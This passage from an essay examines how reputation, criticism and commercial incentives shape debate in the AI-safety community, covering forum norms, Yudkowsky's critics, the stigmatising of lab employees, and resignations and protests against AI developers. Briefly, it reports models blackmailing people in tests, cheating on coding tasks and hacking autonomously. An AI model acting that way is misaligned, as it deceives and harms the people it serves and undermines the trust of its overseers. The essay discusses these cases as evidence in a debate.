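Sabien (2025), in *Obligated to Respond*, calls it a little naive to tell writers, as people often do, that nobody has to answer a comment. When a writer ignores a challenge, some onlookers conclude that the writer has no answer, and Sabien guesses that 10 to 30 percent of people who glance at the exchange will read something into the silence. A careless objection may take ten seconds to write and ten minutes to refute, so the author loses either time or credibility. Sabien doesn't object to critics who want to create this pressure and admit it, but says those who don't want to can easily tell the author to feel free to skip the question.

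Sabien has a history with the subject, as LessWrong's moderators once suspended him and another prolific commenter, Said Achmiz, until each had negotiated terms with them. *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* describes the two as among the site's most complained-about users, but also as having many good qualities that the moderators would be sad to lose.

Some of Sabien's readers did not recognise the pressure he described. One said they judged the argument and the objection for themselves, rarely replied to comments, and had never suffered for it. Another said they often thought less of people who replied angrily, but almost never of people who stayed silent. A third, though, had seen the scores of controversial posts shift in favour of whoever replied last, and thought many onlookers were relying on the two opponents instead of thinking for themselves. Even if the first two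 are right about themselves, an author can't tell which kind of reader they have, and may answer every objection to be safe.

Evidence for the four bad habits is similarly anecdotal. The reward for attacking came up in a dispute about tone, after a critic wrote harshly about the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. In a comment on *Please reconsider your use of adjectives*, a reader defended judgmental writing, arguing that bystanders are more likely to read a post that contains some conflict. If so, someone who patiently develops an idea is competing for readers with people who are attacking one.

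Dai suspected that vague proposals could benefit from their vagueness even when nobody intended it. He worried that Christiano's approach to alignment looked more promising than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's older theoretical work only because it was less mature and had received less criticism. He estimated that people had discussed it online at most a tenth as much as the older work. Several researchers had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections. Authors can also protect themselves by hedging. A commenter on *Are comment disclaimers necessary* thought some defensive writing was unavoidable on the internet because uncharitable readers are virtually guaranteed there.

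Sabien's essay also explains how a loud critic can take over a discussion. A commenter mistakes the author's point for a different one and attacks that. Unless the author works hard to correct the mistake, later readers assume the post was about the commenter's subject all along. Votes can add to the pressure. One LessWrong user complained that one or two strong upvotes are enough to make an objection look widely shared.

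Someone can lose a public exchange and still be right, for instance because their argument is hard to defend quickly. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander wrote that he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics and leave them unable to explain why he was wrong. He thought it would be a terrible idea for people to believe whatever they couldn't refute. A person who expects to lose a public exchange may decide not to start it, though Alexander was writing about listeners and did not draw that conclusion.

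Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, said on Twitter that challenges from LessWrong readers had driven an economist away from alignment research. The economist had posted a theoretical paper there showing that alignment would have a certain property if certain assumptions held. Readers kept objecting that the assumptions were false, and the economist asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was. As far as he knows, the economist never worked on alignment again. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that the story largely misrepresented what happened, but nobody could check because Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist.

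With Russell and others, Hadfield-Menell had developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to help a person while uncertain what that person wants. He meant it as a language for analysing alignment problems, and complained that the community had attacked it as a failed solution. Habryka replied that Russell had promoted it as a solution, and that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on it. Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view there because he had already explained it many times in person and found that exhausting. The model had received plenty of attention, but he didn't think people had understood it.

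### An invented example with points

A small calculation shows how the incentive to be vague could work. The numbers are invented. Suppose a writer can make either a specific claim or a vague one. Critics have a 30% chance of refuting the specific claim, which would cost the writer 10 points of reputation. If it survives, the writer gains 3. On average the writer can expect

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9

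The vague claim impresses people less, so it gains only 1 point, but critics have only a 5% chance of refuting it:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45

A writer who cares about reputation will make the vague claim, even though the specific one is probably right. Now suppose readers respect people who admit mistakes, so a refuted writer who says "I was wrong" loses only 2 points.

| | A refuted writer loses 10 | A refuted writer loses 2 |
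|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| Vague claim | +0.45 | +0.85 |

The specific claim is now the better choice. With these numbers, it becomes better once the penalty falls below 4.6 points. The critics are as good at finding errors as before, and only the readers' reaction to an admitted error has changed.

A lenient penalty has a drawback too, because it leaves readers with more guesses to sort through. With a penalty of 2, a writer who makes a specific claim that is as likely to be wrong as right still gains half a point on average. Even with a penalty of 10, a writer whose specific claim has only a 15% chance of refutation can expect to gain about 1 point, and will make it. The harsh penalty mostly discourages risky claims. That is desirable in an engineering report, but less so in a field with few settled results, where an idea with a 30% chance of being wrong may be among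 the best available.

### Yudkowsky's harsh judgments

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote most of LessWrong's founding essays. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and he was scathing about other people's plans for preventing it. Christiano answered with a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed. A mathematics graduate student then said they had privately written a list much like Christiano's. Christiano and the student both thought, for instance, that Yudkowsky underrated how much researchers could learn from failures that didn't kill anyone.

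"Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. The student replied with six reasons in order of importance, trying to give the true ones and not the flattering ones:

1. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort.
2. The student had no name in the field, was about to start a career in it, and feared looking like a self-impressed newcomer.
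3. Someone more established would probably write a better reply.
4. Posting ideas in public made the student anxious in general.
5. Yudkowsky's list had made the student angry, and a reply might have sounded angrier than intended, which would also have damaged the student's reputation.
6. The student was going to teach a course at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. This accounted for perhaps 1% of the hesitation.

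This is one person's account of their own motives, though an unusually detailed one. Reputation comes up repeatedly, but the main reason was the work involved. Kinder language from Yudkowsky would have helped with the second and fifth reasons but done little about the first.

Others in the discussion put more of the blame on Yudkowsky. One commenter said that when such a respected person writes that everyone else's attempts are useless, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add noise or look stupid. Another said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, because even if Yudkowsky didn't dismiss them, somebody who had learned from his example would. A third thought that people who disagreed with him had to meet a higher standard to be heard. A stranger making a proposal might be risking the only reputation they had, whereas Yudkowsky could be wrong about it without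 much harm to his.

Some people did not mind Yudkowsky's bluntness. One commenter wanted him to be the first to judge their plan, because he was so obviously not trying to look professional that they could trust his verdict. An alignment researcher described ignoring status and asking only whether Yudkowsky's claims were correct, but later added that this was a way to keep thinking clearly and did nothing to fix the forum's incentives. Yudkowsky thought his bluntness had made other people more candid, since the tone of the whole debate had shifted after he became the first to say that everybody was going to die.

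Harsh criticism may save a young field from years of work on bad ideas, and a hopeless proposal would have failed even if its critics had been polite. But nobody in the discussion counted how many people proposed plans before and after the list appeared, or asked whether those who gave up had been the weak ones. In the student's case, Christiano also thought the objections that nearly went unheard were worth making.

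### The demand for testable predictions

Yudkowsky later faced a challenge himself. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening to destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the book being wrong.

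They ask that a theory about how training shapes AI systems predict something about the systems people have now. They do not ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Without such predictions, they say, nobody can test the theory before it is too late. They compare suspecting friendly AI systems of hiding other motives to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. In their view, both are possible, but neither is plausible without specific evidence.

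Yudkowsky and Soares offered some evidence for the theory of alien drives in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, and so counts against it. Barnett and colleagues give no general test for telling an alien drive from a human one, so each side can easily claim the same cases.

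On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader accused them of what Yudkowsky had long before called logical rudeness, for insisting that only one kind of evidence counts. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in experiments, critics dismiss them as artificial. A third thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's preferences were alien, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. A fourth wanted more evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares too, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI advancing as fast as many in the community expected.

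Ngo had already pressed Yudkowsky for predictions in 2021, and Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of thing. People came to trust Newton's theory because its bold predictions came true, but they don't trust probability theory for that reason. Yudkowsky has also said that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, which one forum critic called a cop-out. Yudkowsky's claim is logically reasonable, since someone can know how a chess game against a grandmaster will end without knowing the moves. But it doesn't give outsiders much reason to trust a forecaster who predicts only the endpoint, because they have no record to check.

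Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making the equivalent of the safe, vague claim in the invented example. "Everyone dies" is hardly vague, but critics can't refute it this year or next, so making it carries little of the usual risk of a specific claim. Claims about the nearer future can become just as hard to check if nobody writes them down carefully. One forum writer described repeatedly telling people that language models understood human values better than pessimists had expected around 2015. They would reply that pessimists had never doubted that AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them.

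The same standard applies to Barnett and colleagues. They expect developers to make AI safe the way they made it more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, but they don't say what would show that this was failing. In the comments on his 2026 essay, Ngo cited incidents of autonomous hacking by AI systems as a reason to doubt that technical safety work was going well. People can interpret such incidents as an early sign of lost control if they are pessimists, or as the kind of fault that engineers find and repair if they are optimists. Either interpretation would be more persuasive from someone who had committed to it in advance.

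The essay also shows that people can ignore a public challenge. A LessWrong user who thought the essay was a high-quality critique noticed that nobody seemed to be discussing it there, and posted a summary. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* later reproduced the text on the site with a reader's objections inserted between paragraphs. The pressure to respond that Sabien describes probably depends on whether the people whose opinion matters to the author have seen the challenge.

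### What commenters and authors owe each other

Ngo published a criticism of the safety community in 2026, and the top-voted comment, written by Dai, put more of the blame on bad strategy. Ngo later returned to the comment, frustrated that the first thing people saw beneath his essay engaged so little with its content. He felt he had to treat Dai almost as an opponent to work out how far to believe him. Even if Dai was right, Ngo couldn't tell which of his own points the comment affected, and he complained that Dai had left "all of that interpretative labor up to his readers".

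Another participant thought Ngo was expecting the wrong thing from a comment section. People use comments, the participant argued, for loosely related points that are too small for their own post. They don't owe the author a direct rebuttal and need only avoid presenting a side remark as a refutation of the post. Dai said that he had given specific examples, and that they were relevant because Ngo had praised the early community's intellectual clarity and the examples were of that community's mistakes.

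That explanation took Dai only a few sentences, and including it in the original comment would have spared Ngo some trouble. But Ngo's complaint was partly about the votes. Dai's remark would have been an interesting aside as the tenth comment on the page, but at the top it looked like the community's verdict on the essay.

Years earlier, Achmiz and Habryka had argued on LessWrong about what authors owe commenters. Achmiz held that an author must always answer a simple request to define a term or give an example, and that readers should assume that an author who doesn't is ignorant. He thought a link or someone else's answer would do. Habryka said that this attitude was users' main complaint in interviews about the site. He also said that almost every prominent long-term author he had talked to found it a burden, and that it was the main reason Yudkowsky had stopped writing there. Achmiz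 replied that Yudkowsky's writing had become much worse since he left. Another user said they had occasionally ignored questions and seen no significant ill effect.

Ngo and Achmiz were both asking someone else to do the work of making a disagreement clear. It seems fair to give each part of that work to whoever can do it most easily. The author would define ambiguous terms, since only the author knows what they were supposed to mean and a one-line definition may save hundreds of readers from guessing. The commenter would say which claim the comment is supposed to undermine, which no one else knows. Neither rule would require an author to keep arguing once the point is clear.

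### In defence of open challenge

Open challenge catches mistakes that a sympathetic reader would miss. In the comments on Ngo's essay, someone argued that engineering often comes before theory, and said that the steam engine, for example, came a century before the science of heat. Another commenter replied that James Watt's engine had relied on Joseph Black's research into heat, but agreed that theory also depends on engineering. The correction took a few minutes and improved an argument so minor that few journals would have arranged a review of it.

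A right to ignore questions also benefits some authors more than others. One established writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that if everyone accepted silence, readers would assume that he had a good answer but was too busy to give it, even when he had none. Readers are unlikely to be so generous to a newcomer. Dai makes a similar case for persistent scepticism, which he says led him to criticise the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plans when most of LessWrong supported them.

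Some people admire Achmiz for this reason. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* praises him as the critic to have at hand when one may be fooling oneself: "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." A relentless critic is useful for that, but many of the writers Achmiz questioned had not chosen to value his questions, as this commenter had.

Some targets of criticism take it well. A philosopher who writes a blog against effective altruism reported being regularly invited to speak at the movement's events, and found its members more open to criticism than people in other highly educated communities. The philosopher also reported being frightened at times, and did not want to speak for other critics.

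Open challenge avoids only some of the work of formal review. A journal has to find referees and wait for their reports, while a forum reader can object within minutes. But somebody still has to answer the objection and moderate any dispute that follows. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka says that for roughly seven years he spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to get this one user to comment in a way he considered good for the site.

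### Remedies on forums

Several remedies could make being wrong less damaging to a person's reputation, or make it easier to disagree. There is no good evidence that any of them works, mostly because forums change their rules without measuring the effects.

LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, but posts get only one kind of vote. Some users want both for posts too, because they think people vote down well-argued posts whose conclusions they dislike, which drives away writers with minority opinions. One user said that more than one excellent critic of pessimism about AI had cut back on posting because it was so gruelling. A moderator objected that a long post makes many claims, and that a single agreement score would encourage readers to reduce it to one claim. The Effective Altruism Forum already has both votes on posts, so researchers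 could compare how critical posts fare on the two sites, although the sites' readers also differ.

In the same discussion, someone proposed requiring voters to give a reason for each vote. The moderator thought that this would make voting more than ten times as much trouble and that people would largely stop voting.

Posting anonymously would have protected the graduate student from looking foolish to future employers, but it would also have kept the student from getting any credit. In the invented example, an anonymous writer avoids the loss of 10 points but gives up the gain of 3, so reputation no longer gives them a reason to write. Anonymity also makes careless attacks safer. During the argument about Yudkowsky, a commenter cited a book on preventing disasters that advises organisations against anonymous surveys because they give people the impression that speaking openly is dangerous.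 The book instead recommends regular informal conversations, sometimes with an outsider, since workers may be franker with one than with their boss. The commenter thought anonymous surveys might still suit effective altruists, among whom retaliation against critics seemed fairly common.

In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz objected that he had not failed to learn anything, but disagreed with the moderators about what the rules of a discussion forum should be. In *Three missing cakes or one turbulent critic*, a moderator guesses that fights with Achmiz helped drive away Hoffman, who wrote as Benquo, and says that the site would rather keep Hoffman. In 2017 Hoffman had published one of the few early public criticisms of OpenAI. If the guess is right, a user who saw himself as defending rigour helped drive away a writer willing to challenge a powerful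 company. A ban can protect such writers, but it also shows other critics that moderators decide which of them are worth the trouble.

In a **written adversarial collaboration**, two people who disagree work out their dispute together and publish a joint account of it. One of Sabien's readers suggested that opponents talk privately as soon as they find a real disagreement, then write up the useful parts for everyone else. The reader had noticed that people who played to the audience in public were often curious and ready to concede a point in private. Either person could also leave the conversation without onlookers treating it as a defeat. This format comes closest to lowering the penalty from 10 points to 2, since both people can change their minds in private. Its drawback is that the public sees only what both are willing to publish.

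People have tried parts of this. Yudkowsky and Ngo published long written conversations in 2021, with a summary by another researcher. A commenter on Ngo's 2026 essay talked to him privately and then posted part of their discussion. The argument between Hadfield-Menell and Habryka became readable only after someone collected the Twitter messages into a post. In that post, the researcher Lawrence Chan recalled that Hadfield-Menell had explained the real purpose of his model to him several times, beginning in about 2017. Chan was sad that he had never written it up.

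## Whether to shame people who work for AI developers

Some people who worry about extinction want more social pressure in the debate, provided it falls on those who build the most powerful systems. They want a job at a developer to carry a stigma. They argue that outsiders can't take away staff's salaries or shares, and that the American government opposes strict regulation, but that outsiders can withhold the admiration these jobs bring. One forum writer proposed combining stigma with regulation and financial pressure, and said that even if critics can't affect the money, they "can at least undercut the social status and moral prestige" of the work.

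Prestige matters to some people who work for AI developers, and Ngo counted it among his reasons for joining OpenAI. Shaming also doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind about the danger, because a researcher who thinks the risk is small might still choose another employer if friends and former teachers disapproved. For the same reason, it would work just as well if the fear of extinction were mistaken, so a developer's trouble in hiring people would not be evidence that its work is dangerous.

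### Whom the stigma should cover

Another participant in the same discussion agreed that people responsible for building AGI should face serious social consequences, but objected to extending them to everyone associated with it, which would include engineers who make self-driving cars and even people trying to stop AGI. The first writer largely accepted this, saying that self-driving cars and better matchmaking apps were fine and that only those trying to build a "Sand God" deserved the stigma.

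Safety researchers at AI developers who test models for dangerous behaviour may make a disaster less likely, but they may also make the product easier to sell. One critic complained that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded in the name of safety and had greatly increased the danger. The critic also suspected that researchers who enjoy machine learning too easily conclude that more machine learning is the way to make AI safe. A safety researcher at DeepMind replied that many colleagues openly worried that their work wasn't reducing the risk enough. The researcher would be "completely shocked" if half of them weren't strongly motivated by reducing it, since they could find enjoyable work many other places.

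Both could be right, because sincere people can do harmful work. Outsiders can't easily tell what an employee's motives are or what work they do, but they can easily find out who employs them. A stigma that starts with the people training the largest models would therefore probably spread to all of the company's employees.

### The founders of Mechanize

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, had worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Donors concerned about AI safety had helped pay for Epoch's work. When the three founded Mechanize, which critics accuse of speeding up AI, Holly Elmore publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

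Barnett complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value there. A commenter answered that Elmore was objecting to his alleged use of the results of donor-funded safety work to do the opposite of what the donors wanted, rather than to the start-up as such. Barnett denied this, saying that he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it didn't plan on "meaningfully making use" of tools or data from his earlier jobs. Another reader thought the word "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett called it cult-like to treat an accusation as credible without evidence and after a clear denial, though he later conceded that this language had probably inflamed the argument.

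The accusation weakened as people examined it. The commenter who had explained it accepted a correction that the donors mainly wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding AI up, which is different from paying someone to slow it down. Others pointed out that selling out means betraying your own principles, and Barnett had argued publicly against a slowdown for more than two years.

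One critic made the better complaint that the affair damaged trust. Donors who want forecasts from people with varied opinions now have to worry that some of those people will use what they learn to build AI faster. They may respond by funding only people who agree with them. Another participant thought society recognises a temporary duty not to work for a funder's opponents, but doubted that Barnett had broken it. Donors who want such a duty could write it into their grants, where employees would see it before accepting the money.

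Some participants said that Elmore was on the fringe of effective altruism and didn't speak for it, while another said she had only expressed what many people felt. When Barnett's comment had a score of −1, a reader who found his defence unpersuasive asked others not to vote it below zero, saying it deserved a hearing.

### Why openness attracts blame

Epoch was also criticised at about the same time. The critic who distrusted safety-minded companies pointed out that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of difficult mathematics, and that Epoch staff had left to found a company that would speed up AI. The critic also quoted Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who had written that on balance he supported faster development, partly so that his family and friends could benefit. But the critic felt bad about picking on Epoch, because its people were "being unusually forthcoming about their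 motivations", which exposed them to criticism, and guessed that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three only pretended to care about existential risk.

Sevilla wrote candidly about his views, and people argued about them. One participant concluded from his posts that Sevilla considered existential risk unimportant compared with almost any other issue. Another read his other writing and found that he put the chance of AI turning out badly for humans at 15%. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover, but he did worry that a few people would gain too much power and that humanity would gradually lose its influence.

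Suppose two directors share Sevilla's views but only one publishes them. Critics will quote the one who does. The other can say that better information about AI helps everyone, which keeps donors happy and avoids the argument. In Kuran's formula, the stigma lowers the reputational reward *R* for the honest statement but does not change the private preference *x*. Other directors see what happened and say less, so donors know less about whom they are paying and have more reason to distrust everyone.

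If the critic's guess is right, a stigma based on what people admit would hit the one organisation in four that admits it and miss the three that are deceiving their donors. Judging organisations by what they do, such as whose money they take, what they release and where their staff go next, would reduce the problem but not remove it, since outsiders often learn these things only when an organisation discloses them. Openness did help Barnett in one respect, because his long public record was the best evidence that he hadn't misled anyone about his views.

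### Resigning in protest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to think twice about their work and suggested using the moment to call for different conditions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the views of his posts at 169 million within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI.

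Coxon criticised the AI race more than he criticised his colleagues. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that any company under pressure to race would cut corners. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares in the company vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reported, and published a plan to keep building. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher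 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) called this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

Some people work for AI developers because they believe they do more good inside than outside. Shaming them would work only if it made staying unpleasant enough to outweigh that belief, since it tells them nothing they don't already know. It would also have to reach every developer, because pressure on one company alone confirms its staff's fear that a less careful competitor will win.

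People also disagreed about whether resigning achieves anything. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do about the danger. A former employee who objected to Google's contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that even a mass resignation of engineers would be ineffective. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon's posts, but he was staying in the field and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of developers' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

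Staff had also found a way to object without resigning. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. By 28 July, 533 people from Anthropic, including Amodei, and 330 from OpenAI had signed. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, even though some of their bosses had signed.

Developers could also try to agree among themselves to slow the race. The critic of Epoch wanted Anthropic to hire full-time professional negotiators for this, and guessed that a serious attempt had about a 10% chance of achieving meaningful coordination with OpenAI and Google. The DeepMind safety researcher put the chance at 1–2% and warned that such an agreement might break antitrust law. Even at those odds, staff could more easily demand that their employer hire negotiators than that it stop work.

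### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a signed statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

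*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three charges the Center made against Anthropic. The Center said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it, that in February it dropped its promises to pause development even if competitors didn't, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as Krueger, Yampolskiy, Hadfield-Menell, Soares, Leahy and Elmore. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, though he presumably doesn't share their fears. The list is therefore evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic but doesn't show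 how many people accept the extinction-risk argument. Some signatories run their own AI companies.

The introduction to the statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. The organisers singled out Anthropic because they believed it was the only one that presented itself as an AI safety company and profited from doing so. Benton had written two months earlier that the problem was "not about one particular company". An engineer who turned down Anthropic because of the statement and joined a rival would do nothing to slow the race.

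The statement raises the same problem as the criticism of Epoch, because a developer that never warned about extinction couldn't face this charge. But Sevilla's frankness seems to have brought him mostly trouble, whereas the signatories say Anthropic's warnings help it raise money and recruit. If they are right, it is fair to take away a reward the company hasn't earned. The risk is that other developers will decide to warn less, though they would have less reason to if critics held every developer to the same promises about pausing and lobbying.

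Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the statement. In response to Coxon in September, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down. The Center says Anthropic weakened this policy in February.

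The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record for such a sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A statement published one day earlier was unlikely to change many investors' minds. Its effect on recruitment would take longer to appear, and nobody has measured it.

### Who leaves and who stays

Disapproval from the safety community hurts most when its target respects the community. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 30 of whom worry about extinction. If stigma drives out half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others, the company loses 22 people, and the worried share of those who remain falls from 30% to about 19%. The departures may slow the company down if the researchers are hard to replace. If it can easily hire others who don't mind the stigma, it will soon be working as fast as before with less internal opposition.

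Stigma can also make those who stay more loyal. *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999), by the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner, argued that people in stigmatised jobs often develop a strong shared culture, emphasising the value of their work and discounting outsiders' opinions. Developers' staff can already justify their work on the grounds that someone worse would otherwise get there first. Coxon told Axios of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. Hostility from former friends might strengthen this feeling.

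Critics of developers also lose information if staff stop talking to them. The Anthropic team leader who answered Ngo's essay gave readers a defence they could examine and admitted that he was publishing less than before. He would have had less reason to reply if he had expected readers to treat his job as a disgrace. In another argument about Anthropic's honesty, a forum commenter observed that people willing to attack an organisation publicly are often more combative and suspicious than the facts justify. This lets the organisation dismiss all criticism, including accurate criticism.

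Strong language about developers has also raised fears of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down. His name is among the first 100 or so on the November statement. There is no evidence that stigma against AI jobs caused the attack, but people who want to use stigma have good reason to direct it at the work and not mention home addresses.

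### Lessons from tobacco and oil

Stigma can force employers to pay more for staff. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked students at Cornell University to choose between similar jobs at different employers, such as writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes. Most preferred the charity and said they would need much higher pay to switch. The choice was hypothetical, and graduates with debts might settle for less. Still, the answers support the idea that a bad reputation makes hiring more expensive. AI developers can afford this extra expense more easily than most employers.

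Campaigns to make investors sell their shares in tobacco and fossil-fuel companies offer another comparison. In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury concluded that such campaigns do little direct damage to share prices and that stigma is the greater threat to the companies. They found that restrictive laws had followed almost every campaign they reviewed. This finding is encouraging for people who want to stigmatise AI developers, although growing public anger could have caused both the campaigns and the laws. It also suggests that stigma is more useful for obtaining regulation than for replacing it.

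Transformer argues that public campaigning needn't lead to violence, since the climate movement's decades of warnings about catastrophe haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the effect of campaigning on violence, and it concerns activism in general more than the shaming of employees.

Tobacco differs from AI in that doctors had measured the deaths cigarettes caused by the time the companies became disreputable, so people could disapprove without relying on a forecast. AI developers can point to a billion users and to experts who think extinction very unlikely. Their staff include many people who took the job to prevent a disaster. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, remarked that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. The oil industry has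 no large group of employees like Hubinger, who publicly accept the critics' main fear and believe that leaving would make it more likely to come true.

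## The view that developers' commercial incentives matter far more

On this view, people in the safety community mostly say, and come to believe, things that a few rich companies find acceptable, and they would continue to do so even if everyone on LessWrong became braver. A forum writer who offends colleagues may lose votes, invitations or a grant, but quarrels about tone and courage can seem minor compared with the power of developers, who decide what to build, whom to hire, which results outsiders may see and how much to spend on elections.

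In one forum discussion, a user argued that people who earn their living from AI safety have a motive to call it important, while hardly anyone has a motive to argue the opposite. Another user answered that people who get rich by building AI have a motive about ten times as strong, and listed industries that play down the harm they do, from tobacco to dairy farming. The first user replied that companies often do better by ignoring critics than by refuting them, and that no industry arguments seemed to have reached the forums.

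### Where the talent works

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment under his essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (Habryka, 2026) that the community's sense of how hard alignment is, and of whether developers are on track to build superintelligence safely, is "really quite a lot downstream of the incentives frontier labs face". His reason was that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work for those companies.

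The essay warns against building anything large, such as a kingdom, a scientific field or a social movement, without a plan to protect it from corruption. In one of its parables, a scientist founds a field that attracts careerists, who publish flashy results on the easy problems until the hard ones are forgotten. Habryka fears that AI safety has gone the same way. He is not neutral about the companies, since according to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he gave his worry about Anthropic's alignment plan as one reason for closing an office his organisation ran for the community.

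Nobody publishes a headcount weighted by talent. Stephen McAleese, who has twice tried to count the field, estimated that in 2025 it had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. For Habryka's claim to hold as a simple headcount of technical researchers, developers would need to employ more than 300 of them. That seems high for 2025, though the companies don't publish comparable figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The count also depends on what qualifies as safety work, which in the company's sense, but not in Habryka's, includes stopping a chatbot from writing pornography.

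The claim could still hold if researchers are weighted by talent. If developers employ 200 of the 600 researchers, they have half of the talent when each of their researchers counts, on average, for twice as much as an outsider. Many people in the field might accept that ratio, since developers can outbid other employers, but Habryka gives no weights, and judging talent partly by who got hired would make the argument circular.

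The exact share of researchers who work for developers matters less than it seems, because even a third of the field could set its mood if that third had the best models to experiment on and wrote the papers everyone else read. A bigger gap in the argument is that people choose their employers. Researchers who already think alignment is manageable are more willing to work for a developer, so they may have been optimistic before they drew a salary there.

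### Pay, contracts and permission to publish

An alignment researcher who commented on Ngo's essay said he could very likely make ten times his income by taking a job advancing capabilities. Shares can matter more than salaries, and in October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion worth of theirs. An employee with most of their savings in one developer would lose a lot of money from a long pause, whether or not any colleague disapproved of them. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that long hours among people on similar pay are bad for a researcher's judgment about safety, though this is opinion rather than a finding.

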